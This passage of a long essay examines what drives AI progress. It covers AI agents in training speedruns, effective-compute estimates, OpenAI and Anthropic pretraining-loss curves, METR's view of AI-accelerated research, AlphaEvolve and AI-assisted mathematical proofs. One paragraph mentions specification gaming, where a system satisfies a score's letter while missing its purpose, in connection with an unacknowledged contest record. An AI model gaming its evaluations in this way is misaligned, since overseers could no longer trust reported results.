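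The list of records also leaves out failures. Nobody knows how many people tried new optimisers that were worse than Muon, so we cannot tell from the records which kind of change was most worth trying.

### Records set by AI systems

AI systems have begun to enter the contest too. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave AI agents the program behind each of 19 records and asked them to reproduce the next improvement. The agents struggled even when given detailed hints.

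By April 2026 the official history credited four records jointly to a person and an AI agent. According to Brunborg's list, each cut the time by 0.5% to 1.3%. Two came from speeding up the low-level code that runs on the chips. For another, an agent called Station adjusted the training schedule. Station also found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug people had missed for months.

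METR found none of the four especially original, but they resembled recent human records, and four cases are too few to show that AI systems have shallower ideas. The AI's contribution is also hard to isolate. A person shared the credit each time, and nobody disclosed how closely that person directed the agent, how much compute it used, or how many attempts failed. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the relevant techniques, a problem known as *contamination*. METR (2026) added in a July post that such results are difficult to generalise because people are more likely to report successes.

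The company Prime Intellect published a much fuller record of what its agents tried. It used a version of the contest in which entrants improve only the optimiser and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. In May 2026 two agents did about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours of graphics-chip time, and reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human result. The agents were very good at searching settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and relied on new human records to keep improving.

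This division of labour, in which people supply ideas and AI systems use a great deal of compute to refine them, may already be changing. In June, Backlist (2026) listed a post crediting AI-driven work at the company Recursive with cutting the main contest's time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a larger gain than any of the four earlier AI records. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, a report on an attempt to compare the costs of human and AI progress, called the early speedrun results underwhelming but noted that newer models could change that.

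Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested 18 newer models in August, in 153 autonomous runs. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days and closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting program and the human record. The second-best model closed 53.6%. These percentages imply that the human record had by then fallen to about 2,600 steps, so Fable 5 beat the human record from May by a wide margin but not the newer one.

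## Accounting for progress over time

The speedrun and the re-runs use models that take minutes or days to train. Almost nobody can afford to train several versions of one of the largest models to see which change mattered. To study progress at that scale, researchers collect scores from many years of models and estimate how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

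### Effective compute

Most of these estimates use a quantity that researchers call *effective compute*:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times more operations an older method would have needed for the same result. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) defines effective compute so that it doubles every 12 months, even without new hardware, if each year's innovations halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance.

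Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It then looks at how performance rose with compute under its 2025 methods, and works out that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model. Effective compute has therefore grown tenfold. Physical compute accounts for a factor of 3, and better methods for the remaining factor of about 3.3. Because the factors multiply, the shares come from logarithms:

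log 3 / log 10 ≈ 48% for compute, and log 3.3 / log 10 ≈ 52% for methods

### Estimates for language models

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the first full estimate of this kind for language models. They gathered more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The models differed in size, training data and date all at once, so the team fitted a scaling law with time built into it. In this law, a parameter or a word of training text counts for more in later years, because later methods make better use of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the growth rates add up:

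g_C = g_N + g_D

Here g_C, g_N and g_D are the growth rates of effective compute, effective parameters and effective data. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

The team's central estimate for the total was that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means that methods became 2.7 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3 times. The uncertainty compounds over time. Over a decade, the central estimate implies a gain of about 20,000 times, while the two ends of the interval imply about 340 times and about 100 million times.

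Methods improved faster than hardware, but the team attributed more than half of the overall improvement to growth in physical compute, because companies were also spending far more on each training run. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research institute behind the study, reports that the team tried dozens of ways to model the trend and found that a wide range of rates of progress fit the data. The estimate also excludes everything after pretraining.

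The estimated rate of progress also depends on the level of performance that researchers choose. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* found a doubling time of about nine months for image recognition. An earlier analysis, by Hernandez and Brown in 2020, found that the compute needed to match the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest halved only every 16 months. The newer study argues that a target this low by later standards makes progress look slower than it was. The re-runs of old language designs suggest that this is because the most important improvements help large models more than small ones. Ho's team had assumed that a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Anson Ho has since largely accepted the criticism of this assumption, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

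### Newer estimates

Several later figures seem to agree with Ho's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes two of them, though these and Ho's do not all measure the same thing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about 3 times a year, which corresponds to a halving time of seven and a half months. They based this on the falling price of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, whereas Ho's team counted operations in training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a gain of about 4 times a year, which corresponds to a halving time of six months.

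Other measures give very different answers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at models that reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. A line fitted through these models from 2023 to 2025 gives a gain of 16 to 60 times a year. This figure includes improvements made after pretraining. It may also partly reflect training compute that isn't counted, because a small new model can learn from text written by a larger one. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at only about 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay fixed.

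Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, directly measured how much better data contributes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. Losses were hard to compare between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The gains hardly interacted, since adding separate effects for recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores.

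| What the estimate compares | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| Small models, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× |
| Small models, with new data and new recipes, 2019–2025 | about 1.9× |
| Published language models, 2012–2023 | about 2.7× |
| Prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | about 3× |
| The cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

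Even for a single pair of models, the factor depends on the test. In September 2026 the company Magic described a training recipe that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the reduction is 48-fold on private computer code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Compared with another open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the reduction is 47-fold on the code but only 15-fold on the mathematics.

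Patel and Han's result also shows that effective compute does not divide progress into tools and ideas. In this accounting, "algorithmic" efficiency covers everything other than the number of operations. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gain they measured came from datasets, which are tools. But the datasets improved partly because of ideas. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages upvoted by Reddit users. By 2025 researchers were collecting text from the whole web and training a second program to predict which pages would make a model better. Building this filter took both the idea and experiments to determine which pages it should keep.

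### Ideas that depend on experiments

Those experiments are the main difficulty in using these accounts to estimate what share of progress came from ideas. Researchers find better methods largely by trying them, and each trial uses compute. Some of the progress attributed to ideas may therefore be an indirect effect of having more chips.

Davidson's imaginary company shows how much this could matter. Under the simple accounts, compute was responsible for 48% of a tenfold gain. But suppose that without the extra chips the company would have run fewer experiments and found methods worth only a factor of 1.5. The chips then raised the total gain from 1.5-fold to tenfold, a factor of 6.7, which is 82% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

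Chips can also be worth less without new methods. Suppose the 2025 methods would have worked badly in a larger run, so that tripling the compute would have produced only a twofold gain. The new methods then raised the total gain from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10, which is 70% of the gain. This calculation and the previous one are both correct, but their shares add up to 152% because chips and methods interact, as in the earlier two-by-two example.

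Patel and Han give good reasons to take this reply seriously. As models and computer clusters grow, training signals shrink to nothing or explode, memory runs out, and runs become too slow to finish. Much research on model design removes these obstacles. They argue that its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable, which a measure of savings at a fixed small scale misses almost entirely. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare.

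Some evidence suggests that good methods do not require an enormous number of chips. Magic had far fewer chips than the leading companies and said this was why it focused on efficiency. Its run that matched DeepSeek cost about half a million dollars. But that figure covers only one successful run, and the relevant cost here is that of all the experiments behind the recipe.

Anthropic, a larger company, provides a better test. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that the company's progress recently became about twice as fast, although its training compute did not start growing any faster. This counts against the extreme view that extra research effort achieves almost nothing unless compute also grows faster. Compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace. Davidson also allows that an increase in compute for experiments, which is separate from training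 compute, could be part of the explanation.

### OpenAI's loss curve

The main current dispute over such numbers began on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. He proposes the loss as a measure companies could share and use to set common safety limits.

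OpenAI tested every model on the same set of its own computer code, which it had kept out of training. The measure, *log-perplexity*, is another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take the probability *p* that the model gave to each correct next token, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over all the tokens:

log-perplexity = average of −ln p

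According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of 37% on average (as a geometric mean), and 0.76 means 47%. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), reports that an unreleased model has reached 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

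METR, the organisation that analysed the speedrun records, fitted two straight lines to 13 of these models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. If the new pace continues, OpenAI will reach a loss of 0.70 about two and a half months after the unreleased model, and 0.68 about four months after it.

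The factor of seven depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for it as roughly four to ten. The factor also depends as much on the slow years as on the fast one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, about as much as it would fall in three and a half years at 0.022 a year. So the earlier trend is mostly one early drop followed by a long standstill. From GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average, and the pace in 2026 is about two and a half times that.

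A loss curve by itself also cannot show what caused the improvement. Under a simple power law with an exponent of 0.05, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would require about 37 times as much effective compute. OpenAI could have achieved this by using 37 times as many operations, by making its methods 37 times as efficient, or by increasing both about sixfold.

### Explaining the acceleration

Part of the break could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. He also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects a per-token average. But that change came in 2024, long before the loss began to fall quickly.

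The choice of test seems a more serious concern. OpenAI measured the loss on code, and a company that put more code into its training data would probably improve more on this test than on others. Raschka mentions adjusting the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining.

Anthropic's figures make it less likely that the apparent speed-up is purely an artefact. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. METR found that this loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so we can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their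 levels.

If the acceleration is real, it may still have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information explains most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, it had a new model, internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, while the largest training runs take three or four. OpenAI therefore had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of human research all at once, and then make several quick increases in scale with compute it already had. The post calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

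This explanation fits the long standstill better than any other. It also supports both sides of the argument about chips and methods. Until OpenAI could make large training runs work, neither its spending on chips nor its two years of accumulated ideas did much to lower its models' loss. Whichever arrived last could have looked like the cause of the breakthrough.

A third possibility is that AI systems produced some of the new methods. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *留给人类的时间不多了* (2026) that OpenAI said its coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining. Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027, similar to the recent burst of AI results in mathematics.

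AI-made ideas probably explain little of the initial break, because the models of early 2026 relied on research from the preceding two years, when AI agents were much weaker. Such ideas could explain more of what has happened since. The two accounts also lead to different predictions. If OpenAI has been using up a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. If AI systems are generating more and more new methods, the steep decline should continue or get steeper, even without an unusual increase in compute.

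### Why other measures show no such break

Two other measures of OpenAI's progress show no break in trend in early 2026. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the other is a similar index from METR. This is puzzling because a model that predicts text better should usually be better at other things too.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens to work toward an answer. A company can raise its benchmark scores by improving the second ability while its pretraining loss hardly changes. The researchers think the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Neither index limits how much a model can write, so either kind of progress raises its score. The index could therefore rise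 steadily even if the source of progress changed from reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025 to pretraining in 2026.

This is only a hypothesis, but one pair of models supports it well. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, the main change behind the reasoning models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also points out that pretraining loss misses such gains, because it describes a model before reinforcement learning begins.

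Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had already accelerated on three of four capability measures. It compared several possible curves by how well each predicted later models. The best description of the acceleration was a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. These three measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, a set of unusual machine learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

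The acceleration began at different times at different companies, which affects the case for AI-made ideas. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's speed-up came mostly from AI help with research. Nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's earlier and very similar speed-up, because agents were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. In that case, a single new method invented by people produced both speed-ups.

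METR had access to internal evidence that the blogger did not, so its guess deserves some weight. But METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

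### Data that would separate the causes

Companies could settle much of this with records they probably already have, most simply the compute used for each point on the loss curve. Raschka wants to see OpenAI's chart with training operations on the horizontal axis instead of dates. More compute explains the acceleration if the 2026 models lie on the same line as the earlier ones, while methods or data explain it if they lie well below that line.

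Davidson asks for one more run, in which the company uses its new methods to train a model at the old, smaller scale. In his example, the 2026 methods with 10²⁵ operations perform as well as the 2025 methods would have with 2.5 × 10²⁵. The new methods alone therefore gave a 2.5-fold gain, and the figure of 3.3 is higher only because the company also built a larger model. He suspects that companies calculate the higher figure, but he expects the bias to be small because they probably do so every few months, before compute has grown much.

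Neither measurement would separate human ideas from AI-made ones. That requires a record of who or what proposed each important improvement, when, how many attempts failed before it, and how much compute the experiments used. The dates matter most for gw's explanation, because they distinguish a backlogged idea, such as one from 2024 that entered a model in 2026, from one proposed only a month before it was used.

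| Main cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| More compute | Old methods at the new scale come close to the new loss |
| Better data | The old recipe improves greatly when trained on the new data |
| Stored human ideas | Most improvements date from 2024 and 2025 and waited for a large run |
| New AI-made ideas | AI systems proposed recent improvements that people had not already suggested |

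Even a complete history would not show what people would have found without AI. To estimate that, a company could give randomly chosen research teams less access to its AI systems while keeping every team's budget for experiments the same. It could also vary the budget and keep access the same, to measure how much new ideas depend on compute. Such trials would slow some teams down, and the results would be useful to competitors. Pachocki wrote that even publishing the losses had taken some consideration for that reason, and Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping other developers.

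## What research by AI systems has produced so far

Until a company runs such a trial, the best evidence about AI-made ideas is the work that AI systems have done in public. Most of it is in machine learning and mathematics, where a computer can easily check a result. Each advance could be a new concept, a better search with known methods, or a new tool, and the kind of advance affects what we should expect the systems to do next.

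### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an *evaluator* that scores any solution. A language model then alters some of the better programs found so far, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. The evaluator runs and scores each new version. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the collection. The system also keeps the collection varied, which makes the search less likely to get stuck on one approach. The process typically goes through thousands of programs.

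AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. The ordinary way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes 7. A 4-by-4 matrix consists of four 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods. Its evaluator scored each version of the program by the number of multiplications in the best method that version found.

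Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own training software. According to DeepMind figures quoted in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made one important routine 23% faster and cut the training time of the Gemini language model by 1%. The routine therefore took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Ho and colleagues estimated that language model methods in general improve 2.7-fold a year, which is about 1% every four days.

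The loop runs by itself, but deciding what to score can take a lot of expert work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. The search is easier to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open version of this kind of loop that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. AlphaEvolve is therefore best described as a better search with known methods, and its results are often slightly better tools.

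### A learning rule found by machine

In reinforcement learning, people normally write the rule that turns rewards into changes to a program's parameters. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh and colleagues had a machine find the rule instead.

The team replaced the hand-written rule with a second neural network. While a game-playing program practises, this rule network takes in the player's recent outputs and rewards, and produces a target for each output. The player's parameters θ then move toward the targets:

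θ ← θ − α · ∂D/∂θ

where D is the distance between the outputs and the targets. The rule network has its own parameters φ, which move in whatever direction makes the trained players score higher:

φ ← φ + β · ∂(total reward)/∂φ

Here α and β set the step sizes. Each player chooses moves and also produces extra predictions. The researchers gave these predictions no meaning, so the rule network had to learn how to use them.

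Discovering the rule on 57 Atari games took 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's AI chips. Players trained with it scored higher on those games than players trained with any published human-designed rule, and it also worked well on games not used to discover it. The extra predictions tended to change before important events, such as a large reward. The rule also used later predictions to build the targets for earlier ones, so the search had partly rediscovered *bootstrapping*, a technique people had invented decades before.

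The extra predictions are machine learning's best candidate for a concept that a machine formed by itself. But the rule is closer to a tool than to an idea, because it exists as network weights that a person cannot easily read, argue about, or extend by hand.

### Faster training in 2026

The strongest public examples from 2026 are mostly gains in speed. In one standard contest, entrants train a network to sort small photographs with 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single graphics chip. METR reports that a system built by the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. In the language-model contest described earlier, two agents used 14,000 chip-hours to beat the best human optimiser by 2%.

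OpenAI has reported a larger practical gain. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a *speculator*, a small model that guesses the next few tokens so that the large model only has to check them. The improvements made text generation more than 15% more efficient. This saves compute when people use a model, whereas AlphaEvolve's 1% gain saved compute during training.

AI systems can produce good results on a small budget. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on all five optimisation problems they tried, for a few hundred dollars each. They kept training an openly available language model on its own attempts while it worked on each problem.

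All these systems depend on an automatic score, which limits them in two ways. First, a program can satisfy the letter of a rule while missing its purpose, which is known as *specification gaming*. The organisers of the photograph contest have not acknowledged a later claim of 1.828 seconds, and METR mentions this concern about it. Second, a score that takes little compute to calculate favours improvements that appear in small runs. A search that tests thousands of tiny models could easily reject a scale-dependent improvement, the type that mattered most in Gundlach's experiments.

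### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics needs no telescope or particle accelerator, so it seems a good place to see what AI systems can do with ideas alone. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. The model found arrangements in which the number grows like *n* raised to a fixed power greater than 1. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

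In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) gives the proof and a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case a year earlier.

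The Riemann hypothesis fell on 20 November. It concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians can extend to almost all complex numbers *s*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If Riemann was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x* is off by not much more than √*x*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge's remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

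Three days later Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem. It compares two quantities that anyone can calculate from a square matrix. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are

determinant = ad − bc, permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* matrix are each a sum of *n*! products, which is more than two quintillion when *n* is 20. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps at that size. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the most important result of the year in his field "for now".

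The next day OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^(9/4) operations and no fewer. Decades of work had brought the exponent from 3 down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since given their own proof of it. AlphaEvolve's method for 4-by-4 matrices, applied repeatedly to larger ones, gives an exponent of only about 2.79. The two results answered different questions, but they show how much further AI systems got in eighteen months.

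### New concepts or new combinations?

Among the 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October, mathematicians have studied the proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* especially closely. This hypothesis is weaker than Riemann's. Under it, the zeros stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie, but need not all fall on Riemann's line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one relies on previously hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

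The unit-distance counterexample fits the same description. The model used advanced tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to points on a plane. Few mathematicians had looked for a counterexample, and the route to it was long and tedious, with no early sign of success. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Jacob Tsimerman says AI systems have the advantage of trying all known methods and can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians. Within weeks, people used the new approach to improve the result substantially.

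Research by AI systems can involve a lot of searching, as an August result on the Riemann hypothesis shows. The hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. According to Anthropic, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the full hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 copies of itself to check different approaches. It wrote about 31 million tokens, nearly all of them for the search rather than the final paper. In the same article, James Maynard said that, even on a very optimistic view, none of these approaches could lead to a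 proof of the full hypothesis.

The November proof took a different and more algebraic route. In outline, it estimates one quantity in two ways. Call the main part of that quantity *H*, and let *r* measure how far the primes stray from their expected pattern. One argument, built from a chain of *m* steps, shows that the quantity is at most *H* − *mr* plus an error. Another shows that it is at least *H* minus an error, using a many-dimensional version of the fact that a whole number other than zero is at least 1 in size. Together they give

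H − error₁ ≤ H − m·r + error₂, so m·r ≤ error₁ + error₂

*H* cancels, so nobody has to calculate it. A longer chain strengthens the bound on *r* but also increases the errors, and the best compromise gives exactly the accuracy the Riemann hypothesis requires.

Alpöge traced an early part of the argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler, related problem. Terence Tao's first impression was that the proof uses "the full power of modern developments" in two of the most advanced areas of number theory. Filippo Nuccio, who looked at a breakdown of the proof, thought it contained basically all the number theory of the past 50 years. In these comments, the three describe a very large combination of existing mathematics and mention no new central concept.

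This evidence is limited because experts have had only weeks to study the November proofs, and Fortnow's comment on VP ≠ VNP is about its importance, not whether its concepts are new. A proof that runs to millions of lines of code also contains many definitions, some of which could turn out to be useful concepts that nobody has noticed yet.

New combinations can matter as much as new concepts. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that Einstein formed the concept of space-time by combining differential geometry with the older concepts of space and time. If we dismiss a machine's combinations as mere recombination, we would have to dismiss much of the best human work for the same reason.

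Sometimes the obstacle was a mistaken belief. Quanta Magazine describes an AI system that found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. The paper now appears to be wrong. The system found the object without a new concept, by searching where people had ruled it out. Parker made a similar point about new nerve cells in adult brains, which he thought researchers had been unwilling to look for.

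### Ideas without tools, or a revolution in tools?

These proofs can be read as a triumph of ideas. The results are theorems, and nobody measured anything to get them. The ingredients were already in print, so a person with enough time and patience could in principle have combined them on paper.

A human mathematician may have done something similar. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 12 years without AI. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), the manuscript's most unusual step is to measure functions so coarsely that any zeros outside a narrow strip disappear from the calculation. Masullo then makes the strip as narrow as he likes. If the argument is correct, AI was not necessary to prove the hypothesis. Mathematicians had not accepted it by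 the end of November, so for now it shows only that people still had new ideas about the problem.

The other reading treats the language model and the proof checker as new instruments, and it explains the timing much better. Many of the ingredients had been available for years or decades while very able people worked on these problems. Then the results came within a few months, in several areas of mathematics. It is hard to see what changed in 2026 except the models. The scarce resource was a tool that could search through combinations of known methods for long enough.

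The proof checker, Lean, was also important. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small central program does the final checking. Alpöge's proof first appeared as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who checked it independently, put the chance of an error at roughly zero and found that it relied on only three standard axioms. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Without a checker, the proof would have been almost worthless, because no referee could have read it.

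By Dyson's test, the Riemann proof also counts as a tool-driven advance, because it is a new discovery that people still have to explain. McBurnett quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard describing the field after the announcement: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Physicists were similarly unable to explain the glow of Röntgen's screen when it was first seen.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and deny that it is a proof. They argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof and gain insight from it. This seems right about what mathematicians value, but it is odd to call a theorem unproved when every step of the argument has passed a check. The objection may also not apply for long. Five days after the announcement, a team at Anthropic released a version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent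 of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then published an outline of the shorter version and a longer guide to the original.

Tao has argued that mathematicians should care less about proving something first and more about digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". If they follow his advice, the change would begin to look like a Hacking-type revolution, with new standards and new kinds of work but no overthrown theory. The mathematician Kit Yates expects a change on that scale. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the result to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which professional players first took for a mistake and later admired.

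Crediting the proofs to a new tool also has a weakness, because the tool itself was built partly from mathematicians' ideas. Unlike a telescope, which contains no astronomy, the language model that searched for the proofs learned from nearly everything mathematicians have published. Priestley's test for the "goodness" of air depended on earlier ideas too, though on a much smaller scale.

### Could a machine start a Kuhnian revolution?

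A proof settles a question that people have already asked. It is harder to replace the concepts scientists use to frame their questions, and in 2009 the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams argued that machines could not do this. They allowed that machines might contribute to normal science, but wrote that "we see no mechanism by which they could create a Kuhnian revolution" and so establish a new physical law.

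Kaiser and colleagues think this was reasonable in 2009, when programs could find an equation to fit a set of measurements only after a person had told them which quantities to use. No program of the time could handle concepts flexibly. The paper proposes three abilities that a machine would need:

1. It can form mathematical conjectures, derive consequences and prove them.
2. It can represent, combine and alter concepts, both scientific and everyday ones.
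3. It can join the two by adjusting the mathematics to fit the concepts, and the concepts to fit the mathematics, until it has a statement that an experiment could test.

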